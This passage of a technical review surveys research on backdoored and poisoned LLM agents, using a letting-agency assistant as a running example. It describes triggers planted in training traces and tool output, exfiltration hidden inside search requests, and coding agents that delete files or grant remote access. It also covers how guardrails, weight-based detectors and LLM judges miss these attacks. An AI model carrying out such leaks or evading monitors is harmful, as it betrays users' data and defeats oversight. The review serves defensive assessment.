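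Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the τ-Bench traces poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the smallest Qwen model and about 99.7% of the time on the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. The backdoor could also carry over to tasks the model had not trained on. When the researchers moved the 7-billion-weight model from retail to airline tasks, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time, but the smallest model leaked in only 1% of airline cases.

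The attack's success also depended on the kind of trigger. On WebArena at a 5% poison rate, a trigger made of ordinary prose worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a random-looking string of the same length. Raising the poison rate to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59%, but cut the agent's task success rate from 21.6% to 11.4%. A reviewer who searched the data only for gibberish could therefore miss the more effective triggers.

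Boisvert and colleagues say that the poisoned agents did their ordinary work about as well as cleanly trained ones. On τ-Bench, the 7-billion-weight model completed 22.6% of tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after clean fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning on data that was 5% poisoned. Each figure has a reported error of about 2.6 points, so part of the roughly six-point gap between the clean and poisoned models may be chance. A developer who compared the poisoned model with the original would see a large improvement, and few developers would have a cleanly trained version to compare it with.

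### Clean fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor

In the second threat model, the developer unknowingly starts from a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean data. On τ-Bench, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. When fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, the success rate stayed at 100%.

The τ-Bench test was fairly easy for the backdoor to survive. The researchers had planted it with a 50% poison rate, 20 times the rate that had already been enough. Only 70 of the clean examples came from τ-Bench, all of them airline tasks, and the rest were general examples of tool use. In the main runs, the clean training also used a tenth of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The WebArena test is better evidence because the clean data came from the same source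 that the researchers had poisoned. The attack still succeeded every time, although the original poison rate was again high, at 25%. Neither test shows whether a backdoor planted with only 100 traces would last as well.

These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, but developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues expect that if this stage rewards only the final outcome, it will leave the backdoor in place or even strengthen it, because a backdoored agent still completes its tasks. They suggest that rewarding individual steps might work better, but they tested neither idea.

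Reinforcement learning may also give attackers a way in. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack on developers who train their agent alongside policies (decision-making programs) that other people supply. The attacker's policy takes only legitimate actions in the shared environment, but these poison the data the victim learns from. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at its peak and cut the victim's rewards by 80%. The attack made the victim perform worse, so the study doesn't show that a language-model agent would learn to leak data in the same way.

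### Poisoning the environment instead of the dataset

For the third threat model, Boisvert and colleagues injected instructions into material a teacher would read. On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools, which appeared to keep compliance records, and its results contained an instruction to pass on the customer's details. On WebArena, the instruction was in a part of the page that a human visitor wouldn't see.

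The web traces had to pass two automatic checks. The researchers followed NNetNav, a method that runs hundreds of "explorer" agents with different personalities, all using a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Every four steps, another Llama agent reads a summary of the explorer's actions and writes a goal that fits them. A third judges whether the whole trace makes sense for that goal, and the method keeps only traces with high scores. Boisvert and colleagues call these checks "rather tricky" to get past. But both test whether the trace is coherent, and one unnecessary call in a sensible trace may not lower its score much.

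In the final training sets, 1,242 web samples (2.3%) and 200 τ-Bench samples (5%) were poisoned. After fine-tuning, the researchers gave the student models the same injected text that had misled the teacher model. The τ-Bench student leaked the data every time and the WebArena student about 92% of the time. Fine-tuning also raised task success from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench, slightly above the cleanly trained model from the direct-poisoning tests, and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena.

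To estimate its own risk, a vendor would also need to know how often its teacher model follows injected instructions and how many of the resulting traces pass its filters. The explorers in this experiment ran on a model from 2024. A teacher that followed fewer injected instructions would produce fewer contaminated traces, perhaps too few for the attack to work.

### Is this only prompt injection?

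The trigger in these tests is itself an injected instruction, so the student might be obeying it as many agents would without any poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested it by measuring how often the student obeyed the same injection without the poisoned training.

| Benchmark | Student before fine-tuning | Student after poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% |
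| WebArena | 41% | 91.65% |

They conclude that environment poisoning makes a model more vulnerable to prompt injection. The increases are large, but they are measured against an untuned student, and the same student fine-tuned on clean traces would be a better control. Before fine-tuning, the Llama student completed only 0.6% of the web tasks. Clean training alone would have made it better at reading pages and making valid calls, and perhaps at carrying out an injected instruction. It might equally have taught the student to stick to its task. If a cleanly trained student had obeyed the τ-Bench injection half the time, for example, the poison would account for 50 percentage points of the increase rather than 83.

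The poison probably still explains much of the effect. In the direct-poisoning tests, the trigger contained no instruction, so it should not have made a clean model leak anything. Yet similar numbers of poisoned traces produced success rates close to 100%, so a student model can evidently learn to link a piece of text to an action from a small number of examples. The researchers had already trained a clean τ-Bench student, so running the missing control on that benchmark would have taken little extra work.

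The comparison also covers only the injection that the teacher had seen, so it doesn't show whether the student would obey others. If the student has learned to obey only that text, the result is close to an ordinary backdoor, and the letting agency could stop the attack by blocking the text. If the student has become readier to obey injections in general, the result is closer to PoisonedAlign, and an attacker could get around the block with new wording.

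### Screening the traces before training

The vendor could run a guardrail model over its traces before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tried four such models. Each cell in the table lists the share of poisoned samples caught, then the false-positive rate.

| Guardrail model | Direct, WebArena | Direct, τ-Bench | Environment, WebArena | Environment, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
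| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

None of the guardrails was much use against direct poisoning, where the trigger looks harmless and the malicious call looks like any other call. Environment poisoning leaves more evidence because the trace contains the injected instruction, and AprielGuard detected it in more than two-thirds of the web samples with no false alarms. The paper suggests that the injection disabled some of the other guardrails, since they detected even less environment poisoning than direct poisoning. But their detection rates fell only from 1% or less to zero, which is weak evidence for that explanation.

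If the vendor discarded every web sample that AprielGuard flags, 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned samples would be gone and about 381 would remain. (The paper gives the number as 372, which would require a detection rate of 70%.) Both numbers are above 225, the fewest that had any effect in the direct-poisoning test, and Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the attack would still work after filtering. But at 225 the attack had only begun to work, and the 99% success rate came with 454 samples and a different trigger. With 381 left, the attack might succeed rarely or almost always. The filter would still be worth running, since it flagged no clean data in this test.

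In the same calculation for τ-Bench, GPT-OSS-Safeguard catches 20.8% of 200 poisoned traces and leaves 158, well above the 100 that had produced 97% success. It also flagged about half of the clean traces, because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card numbers. It often flagged poisoned traces for the same reason, and the researchers counted these as misses because it had identified the wrong part of the conversation. A vendor that discarded every flagged trace would therefore remove more than 20.8% of the poisoned ones. If it removed half of them, about 100 would remain, close to the number at which the attack started working, and the vendor would also lose about half of its clean data.

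### Watching the finished agent

Boisvert and colleagues also tested two guardrails, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, which inspected what the agent read and did and stopped the task if they found a problem. When the models were heavily poisoned, the attack still succeeded every time on τ-Bench. On WebArena, its success rate fell from 100% to 95% with Granite Guardian and 94% with LlamaFirewall.

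Watch the Weights, the detector of unusual internal activity mentioned earlier, subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the main directions of change. It measures how strongly the model's activity lines up with those directions, and flags any task for which the result falls outside the normal range seen on clean data.

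It raised false alarms on nearly every harmless task, which the researchers attribute to the data they used to define "normal". For τ-Bench, that data was mostly general tool-use examples, so legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal. For WebArena, they used 10,000 traces from a different collection. A firm with plenty of clean records of its own agent's work might get fewer false alarms, but it would also need the model's weights from before the suspect training.

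For the last defence, the researchers asked three versions of GPT-5, a general-purpose model family released in 2025, whether the agent's behaviour looked dangerous. The table again gives the share of backdoored actions caught, then the false-positive rate.

| Judge | WebArena | τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% / 0% | 87.5% / 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% / 0% | 23.1% / 34.3% |

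GPT-5 mini was perfect on WebArena, but on τ-Bench it missed every attack and flagged most of the harmless cases. The full GPT-5 model, the largest of the three, missed most attacks on both benchmarks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks to context. A call that sends data somewhere is not malicious in itself, so a judge can recognise a leak only by comparing the call with the user's goal and the agent's earlier actions.

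The judges' instructions may also have affected their results. The WebArena prompt listed exfiltration among the things to look for, but the τ-Bench prompt did not, even though the backdoor leaked data. Adding it might have helped the judges catch more attacks on τ-Bench, but it might not have reduced false alarms, because an agent that routinely handles customers' personal details takes many harmless actions that resemble leaks.

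## How a backdoored agent leaks data or does harm through its tools

A backdoored agent can do harm with the same tools it uses for its job. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools), gives the example of an agent that reads a file and then sends an e-mail. Each call looks legitimate, and only the movement of data from one to the other reveals the leak. This argument is based on how the tools work, so measurements have to come from experiments on backdoored agents.

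### Where a trigger can sit

A backdoor's trigger can be in the user's request or in what the agent's tools return. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested both places on a web-shopping agent that ran on a small Llama 2 model. The attacker wanted the agent to favour one brand of shoe. When the trigger was a customer's request for a certain type of shoe, the agent searched only for that brand. When the trigger was in the search results, the agent searched normally but chose the brand whenever it appeared.

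With 50 poisoned traces, the attack worked every time when the trigger was in the request and 78% of the time when it was in the search results. A clean agent behaved the same way in 7% to 9% of the search-result tests, so the backdoor added about 70 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also attacked the agent's intermediate steps, so that the final answer stays correct but the agent reaches it through a tool the attacker chose. In their example, the agent sent its translation work to one particular service. The user got a good translation, but whoever ran the service could have read the text. The trigger was still in the user's request, which asked for a translation, but the effect was only in the intermediate steps, so a user who reads just the final answer won't see it.

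In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) distinguished active attacks, in which the attacker types the trigger to the agent directly, from passive ones, in which the attacker leaves it somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page. They poisoned half of the fine-tuning data for three open models with 6 to 13 billion weights. In at least 85% of tests with the trigger, the agents downloaded and ran an attacker's program, clicked a planted button or bought a planted product. They never did so without the trigger. With less poisoned data, the results varied by task. Under one fine-tuning method, poisoning 20% of the data produced a success rate of over 90% in web navigation but only 35% on operating-system tasks.

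These models are old and small, and Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains and publishes the model, so we can't infer much from the results about the risk to a given agent today. But the results show that screening the user's request isn't enough, because the trigger can arrive through a tool.

### How one step sets off the next

The result of each step stays in the agent's context, so a trigger can enter at one step and take effect at a later one. Suppose somebody at the letting agency asks the assistant to find a plumber and arrange a visit. The assistant searches a directory, chooses a firm, looks up the tenant's details and writes to the plumber. The directory entry contains a trigger, which has no effect at first because the assistant has nothing worth stealing yet. Two steps later, the tenant's details and the trigger are both in the context, and the assistant makes the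 call that leaks the details. That call could look normal to someone who inspected only that step, because the job requires sending messages.

A trigger can also pass between agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical company in which some agents can only draft text while others can change files and cloud accounts. An agent in the first group can't delete anything, but it can pass the triggering message to one that can.

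In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how attacks spread through an agent's work. They ran seven published attacks on agents that answered questions, wrote code, used the web or drove a simulated car. One attack on the agent's planning succeeded 12% to 22% of the time on question answering and coding with five open models, but 92% to 98% of the time on driving. They attribute the difference to compounding, because each bad driving decision changes the situation for the next one.

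That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for all the results. On closed models, the same attack did about as well on coding as on driving. With GPT-5 mini, for example, it succeeded 51% of the time on coding and 44% on driving. The attacker's goals also differed between tasks, and a sudden stop may be easier to cause than a deleted database.

In the paper's best-known figures, Feng and colleagues report "trigger persistence" of 44% for planning attacks, 78% for memory attacks and 60% for tool attacks on GPT models. These are average attack success rates, so they don't measure how many steps a trigger lasted. The researchers also produced the attacks by altering one component's output while the agent ran, so the study is better evidence about how bad text spreads through a context than about backdoors in a model's weights.

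### Back-Reveal: a leak that looks like a search

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) put a backdoor in the weights of an agent with access to users' personal data. In their attack, Back-Reveal, the attacker fine-tunes an open model into a specialist assistant, such as one for people looking after a relative with Alzheimer's disease, and publishes it for anyone to download. Whoever installs it connects two ordinary tools. One reads the assistant's stored notes on the user, which may include a name, location, contact details and past conversations. The other fetches information from the internet.

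The trigger is a combination of one to five words that are common in the specialist field. The attacker doesn't have to send the victim anything, because people who use such an assistant will sooner or later ask a question containing the words. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The agent calls the memory tool and receives the user's stored profile.
2. It runs a real search for the answer. Alongside this, it sends a request that looks like another search but carries the profile to the attacker's server.
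3. The server returns useful information about the topic.
4. The agent answers the user's question.

The user sees a helpful answer. In Zhang and Pei's comparison, the log of a theft contains only one more request than a normal log. They point out that agent software usually asks permission for a tool as a whole, so a user who allows web searches has allowed every request the search tool will make. Many interfaces also shorten long web addresses, which can hide the stolen data from anyone who checks them.

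Zhang and Pei tested three open models in three fields: livestreaming, dementia care and AI education. For each configuration, they asked 1,000 questions with a trigger and 5,000 general questions without one. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the memory tool and then made a request to the attacker's server. They ran all the tests in a sandbox with invented user data.

| Model | Activation with trigger | False activation, one-word trigger | False activation, longer triggers | Conversation score before and after |
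|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 94.3–98.2% | 1.2% | 0.1–0.3% | 7.89 → 7.82 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 95.2–98.6% | 1.0% | 0.1–0.3% | 8.05 → 7.98 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 96.2–98.8% | 0.8% | 0.1–0.2% | 8.21 → 8.14 |

The conversation scores come from MT-Bench, which rates a model's replies out of 10. Each model's score fell by less than 1%, so a developer who checked only the quality of the models' answers would have had no reason to worry. But MT-Bench doesn't test tool use, so the scores can't show whether the backdoor made the models worse as agents.

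A careful developer would have had a better chance of detecting the backdoor from its false activations. At these rates, 5,000 general questions would produce between 5 and 60 requests to an unfamiliar server, depending on the model and trigger. A developer who ran the questions with the tools connected and logged every outgoing request could spot these requests without knowing the trigger.

General questions are also an easy test of whether a backdoor stays inactive without its trigger. A dementia-care assistant mostly gets questions about dementia care, and many will contain one word of a two-word trigger. Zhang and Pei don't report how often such near misses set off the backdoor. If they often do, the attack would steal more data but also be easier to find.

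The high activation rates came from a large amount of poisoned data. Zhang and Pei generated 125,000 triggered examples for each field, while 100 poisoned traces were enough for Boisvert and colleagues on τ-Bench. An attacker who trains the whole model can use this much poisoned data, so Back-Reveal mainly concerns people who download a finished model. It is less useful for estimating what an attacker could achieve by slipping a few examples into another developer's dataset.

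Filters that rank or screen retrieved text did little to stop the attack because they examine what the agent receives, not what it sends. Zhang and Pei suggest egress control, among other measures, but didn't test any of them. The attack requires an agent that stores private data and can contact arbitrary servers. Zhang and Pei consider this combination common among people who run open models themselves and less common in centrally hosted services that restrict connections.

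### When returned text renews the backdoor

The leak can continue over several messages. The attacker's server can return text that contains more trigger words, and the agent may repeat them in its answer. Those words stay in the context, so the backdoor can fire again even if the user's next message contains no trigger. The returned text can also lead the agent to ask for more information, such as where the user lives or what insurance a parent has, and the agent can then send the user's reply to the attacker. Once the server stops returning trigger words, the agent is supposed to go back to normal, so a user who became suspicious later might find nothing odd.

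Zhang and Pei illustrate this with two sample conversations, but they didn't measure how often returned text reactivates the backdoor. The activation rates in the table come from triggers in the user's own question. To estimate the leak over a longer conversation, they assumed activation would be just as likely on every later turn.

Their estimate uses an invented profile with 10 fields, such as name, age and e-mail address. Each successful turn leaks up to two new fields. They calculate the chance of success on one turn by multiplying the activation rate, 97%, by the share of the attacker's returned text that reaches the model. With the stricter of the two filters they tested, the result is p ≈ 0.79. They then print this formula for the expected number of fields leaked after T turns:

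expected fields ≈ min(2 × (p + p² + … + p^T), 10)

For five turns, the formula gives 2 × (0.79 + 0.62 + 0.49 + 0.39 + 0.30), or about 5.2 fields, but Zhang and Pei report about 7.8. The formula's result is lower because p^t is the chance that every turn up to t has succeeded, so it stops counting after the first failure. If each turn is a separate attempt, the expected number is 2 × 5 × 0.79, or about 7.9. This is closer to the reported figure and matches Zhang and Pei's description of their method.

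The paper gives lower estimates for less cooperative users, who may change the subject or stop replying. It multiplies p by the chance that the user continues and the trigger stays in the conversation. These estimates don't match either calculation.

| Chance of continuing, each turn | Reported fields after five turns | Printed formula | Separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
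| 75% | 5.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Which calculation is more realistic depends on what happens after a failure. If the attacker's text doesn't reach the model on one turn, the next turn has no fresh trigger words, and the attack may end there, as the printed formula assumes. But the attack could resume if older trigger words are still in the context or the user types new ones. The true figure might lie between the two results, if the assumed activation rate holds at all. Zhang and Pei call the 7.8 an upper bound for a cooperative user.

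The estimate also doesn't separate data already in the agent's memory from details the attacker still has to coax out of the user. Data in memory leaves with the first request, before the server has returned anything, so neither a filter on returned text nor an uncooperative user can stop it. They can only limit the loss of further details. The letting agency's inbox already holds bank details and passport copies. If the assistant could read and send them all at once, a single activation would do most of the damage, and it wouldn't matter much whether a five-turn conversation leaked five further details or eight.

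### Backdoors in coding agents

Coding agents have more powerful tools than most agents, because they can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Earlier research on coding backdoors focused on the code a model wrote. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, the year stated in the prompt determined whether a model wrote secure or vulnerable code, and this behaviour survived later safety training. The model only produced text, so somebody had to use the code before it could do harm.

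In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained models to take harmful actions directly. They poisoned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, and ran them in the coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Pi. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and executes its calls, often with the user's privileges. The companies behind these harnesses usually supply their own models, but the researchers used the poisoned Qwen models instead.

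Syros and colleagues trained separate backdoors for three kinds of harm. One deleted the project's files, another made the computer send the attacker every command anyone later ran on it, and the third gave the attacker remote access to the machine. The user's request was always harmless, such as summarising a project. The trigger was in the name or text of a file that the agent would come across while carrying out the request.

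Poisoned traces made up about 17% of the training set in some experiments and about 25% in others. On held-out tasks similar to the training data, the attacks succeeded 86% to 100% of the time at both rates. The researchers then tested the models on five open-source projects that were not in the training data, with 20 runs on each. Among runs in which the agent came across the trigger, the average success rate was 33% to 63% at the lower poison rate and 84% to 95% at the higher one.

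The results behind those averages varied widely. At the lower poison rate, the smaller model deleted the files in every run on one project and in none on another. A tester who used the right trigger but tried only the second project would have concluded that the model was safe. False activations occurred in only one of the 12 combinations of model, harm and poison rate, at an average of 5%.

Poisoning made the models worse at coding, so Syros and colleagues then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. They report that after this training, the poisoned models can outperform the clean ones. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks.

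| Model and benchmark | Clean model | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion weights, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

Only the smaller model beat its clean version outright, and only on TerminalBench-Lite. The larger model also beat its clean version on that benchmark if tasks that timed out are excluded, but it recovered nothing overall on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison favours the poisoned models because only they got the extra reinforcement learning. With the same training, the clean models might have improved as much or more.

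The backdoor's success rate hardly changed during reinforcement learning, going from 94.8% to 96.2% on the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% on the larger. Among the experiments described here, this is the first to directly support Boisvert and colleagues' prediction that training which rewards only finished tasks would leave a backdoor in place. But the training lasted just 12 steps on one model and 22 on the other, so a developer's much longer run might have a different effect.

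**Moving to other software.** Syros and colleagues made the poisoned traces with Claude Code, and the data-leaking backdoor worked best there, succeeding on average 97% of the time with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. Without any changes, it also worked 74% and 77% of the time in Pi, and 37% and 63% in Codex. The researchers attribute the lower rates in Codex to differences in how the model has to write commands there.

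An attacker can also tie the backdoor to one harness. In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if the trigger appeared and the harness offered a particular tool. When the tool was available, the backdoor succeeded 63% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. It never succeeded when the tool was missing or when the model ran in Pi. A firm that tests a downloaded model without some of the tools it will have after deployment could therefore miss such a backdoor.

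Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and in the successful attacks they acknowledged the trigger there. When the researchers removed the acknowledgement from the poisoned traces, the attack succeeded on unfamiliar projects at most 1% of the time. Someone who monitors the reasoning might therefore catch this particular attack. However, Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless, so harmless-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

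### What an attacker could steal or damage

Experiments have demonstrated some of the possible harms with real tool calls, and others only in a model's text output. The table covers only backdoored models.

| Loss or harmful act | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stored user profiles | Demonstrated with tools | Zhang and Pei; Boisvert and colleagues |
| The user's goal | Demonstrated with tools | Boisvert and colleagues |
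| Commands run on the user's computer | Demonstrated with tools | Syros and colleagues |
| System prompts | Demonstrated in text only | Chen and colleagues, for a password in the prompt |
| Other credentials | Argued | Zhang and Pei name them as a target |
| Deleted files | Demonstrated with tools | Syros and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program | Demonstrated with tools | Wang and colleagues |
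| Remote access for the attacker | Demonstrated with tools | Syros and colleagues |
| Unwanted purchases | Demonstrated with tools | Wang and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
| Phishing links | Demonstrated in text only | Chen and colleagues |
| Insecure code | Demonstrated in text only | *Sleeper Agents* |
| Changed permissions | Argued | Follows from the tools some agents have |

Some harms that have not been demonstrated could plausibly follow from ones that have. Developers occasionally type passwords or access keys into commands, so a backdoor that copies every command would probably collect some. Wang and colleagues' web agent clicked a button that an attacker had planted. The researchers suggest that such a button could lead to a phishing attack, but they measured only the click. Their operating-system agent could manage user permissions as part of its normal work. Its backdoor had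 a different goal, but an attacker with remote access could presumably change permissions too, without further use of the agent.

Harms also differ in how soon anyone would notice them. Syros and colleagues distinguish actions that end the agent's task from those that run alongside it. Deleting a project's files ends the task because nothing is left to work on, and the user will find out almost at once. A leak can run alongside the task, so the agent still delivers what the user asked for. If the letting agency's assistant deleted the inbox, the staff would know that morning, but if it copied the inbox to a stranger, they might not find out until a tenant reported that their bank account had been emptied.

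What a backdoor can do depends on the agent's permissions, so the same downloaded model could be harmless in one office and disastrous in another. Matsuoka points out that a model without a network connection can't send data out, whatever its weights contain, and that an agent without write access can't delete protected files. He also warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence that any particular released model is malicious. Researchers planted all the backdoors listed in the table, using models they controlled, and the success rates apply only once a victim is running such a model and the trigger has appeared.

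## Judging whether an attacker could do this to a given system

To judge whether any of this could happen to a particular agent, an assessor can ask four questions in order:

1. Who could have influenced the model's training data or weights?
2. Who can put text in front of the agent while it works?
3. What private data can the agent reach?
4. Where can it send data?

The answers for the letting agency are discouraging. Its vendor used a public dataset, traces from live websites and a model that someone else had trained. Anyone who knows the office's email address can write to the assistant. The inbox holds bank details and passport copies, and the assistant can send email to any address. The agency can answer the last three questions itself, but only the vendor can answer the first, and perhaps only in part.

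### The lethal trifecta and what a backdoor changes

The last three questions are close to a rule of thumb from the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can get text to an agent with all three may be able to make it fetch the private data and send it out. External communication includes loading an image or showing the user a link, because the web address can carry data. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

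He advises people who combine their own tools to avoid having all three in one agent. Suppose a firm follows this advice by removing the untrusted content. Its assistant reads only files that staff have written, but it can still send e-mail. An outside attacker then has no way to give instructions to a clean model. But if the model is backdoored, the trigger might be a phrase that staff use every week, as in Zhang and Pei's dementia-care assistant, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything.

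A backdoor therefore makes the second ingredient unreliable as a place to stop the attack. The other two still work, because a backdoor gives the agent no new access. Matsuoka writes the conditions for a leak as a conjunction:

leak = secret in reach AND trigger AND authority to act AND route out AND attacker able to receive

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. Destructive acts require fewer conditions, since an agent can delete a file without a way to send data out or anyone to receive it. An assessor concerned about damage as well as theft should also ask what the agent can change.

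Matsuoka's list of possible triggers also widens the second question, because it includes dates, the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions and details that build up over several turns. Knowing who can send the agent text won't rule out these triggers.

### Five ways to reach the training data or the weights

| Route | What the attacker has to do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages used in pretraining | Publish text that a crawler collects | No control over what the developer keeps, and much clean training follows |
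| Shared datasets | Contribute examples, or take over a web address on the dataset's list | The developer has to choose that dataset |
| Paid labelling | Get work with a contractor, or recruit someone there | The developer may check the work |
| Collected traces | Control a site or tool that the teacher agent uses | The teacher has to obey, and the trace has to pass the filters |
| Downloaded models | Publish a useful model with a backdoor in it | Someone has to install it |

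Web pages are the route open to the most people. By one estimate from 2023, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would have poisoned about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting text into a training set at all, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

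Paid labelling puts the attacker closer to the finished model, but researchers know less about how practical it is. An attacker can poison collected traces without an insider.

Downloaded models give the attacker by far the most control. Whoever publishes the model chooses the amount of poison, can test the backdoor before release and doesn't need to get past anyone else's data filter. Matsuoka points out that someone other than the original developer could add a backdoor while fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. He also argues that a developer's nationality or brand is no evidence that a model is safe or unsafe, so the assessor should ask exactly which file the firm runs and who has altered it.

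A firm that rents a model from a large provider usually can't inspect the pretraining data, but it can still ask who fine-tuned the model and on what data. If it gets no answer, it is prudent to assume that someone could have planted a backdoor and to focus on the other three questions.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack in their tests depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Researchers used to estimate how much text an attacker would need to plant as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe because most attackers couldn't write even 0.1% of an enormous dataset.

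The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every run three times, for a total of 72 models.

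The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger, and fitted an equation to the results:

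success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. If n increases from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The authors warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the equation can't predict the results of other runs.

The result has three limits that matter to an assessor. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but a much simpler behaviour than finding a file and sending it to someone. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive a realistic version of the training that turns a pretrained model into a product.

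Their smaller tests suggest that defenders can weaken a backdoor with later training. They gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and further clean pretraining slowly weakened it. "Simulated alignment", which trained the model to answer German questions in English, then cut the attack's success rate almost to zero. On GPT-3.5, about 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. But this training targeted the specific behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't target it as precisely.

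### From pretraining to a working agent

*Training-to-Runtime Supply Chain Attacks on AI Agents*, a two-page poster by Ha and Lee at the MobiSec conference in December 2025, proposes combining this kind of poisoning with an agent's web search. In the proposed attack, the attacker publishes poisoned documents that look like technical manuals. A company pretrains a model on them, and other firms build agents on that model. The backdoor activates only when the system prompt names a certain service, the user asks about a certain topic and the agent uses its search tool. The agent then sends private data out in what looks like another search.

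Ha and Lee ran no experiment on the full chain or any link in it, and they leave validation to future work. They cite Souly and colleagues to claim that deployed models would keep the backdoor, but that study did not establish this. The figure of 250 documents also doesn't transfer to a backdoor with three conditions and a more complicated action. The proposal involves no prompt injection, since the service and its user supply every part of the trigger.

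In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported the closest test of such a chain in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data for this later training, including supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a program that the attacker could change at any time after the model's release.

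One trigger was an odd string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the target's computers, so the user's own request could contain it. The table shows results with the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, measured as how often the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 tries.

| Model size | Path in the user's request | Injected string |
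|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples without a trigger, so the poison caused the behaviour. This is good evidence that a pretraining backdoor can survive ordinary agent training. Hu and colleagues say that the earlier study by Souly and colleagues also showed this, but the text of that study contradicts their claim.

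The rates look high because they count 32 tries as one success if any of them works. If every request were equally likely to set off the backdoor, 92.7% would mean about 8% per try, and 10.5% about 0.35%. The true averages could be higher, because some requests may set off the backdoor far more often than others. Either rate might be enough for an attacker with thousands of victims, but both are too low for one with a single chance at the letting agency.

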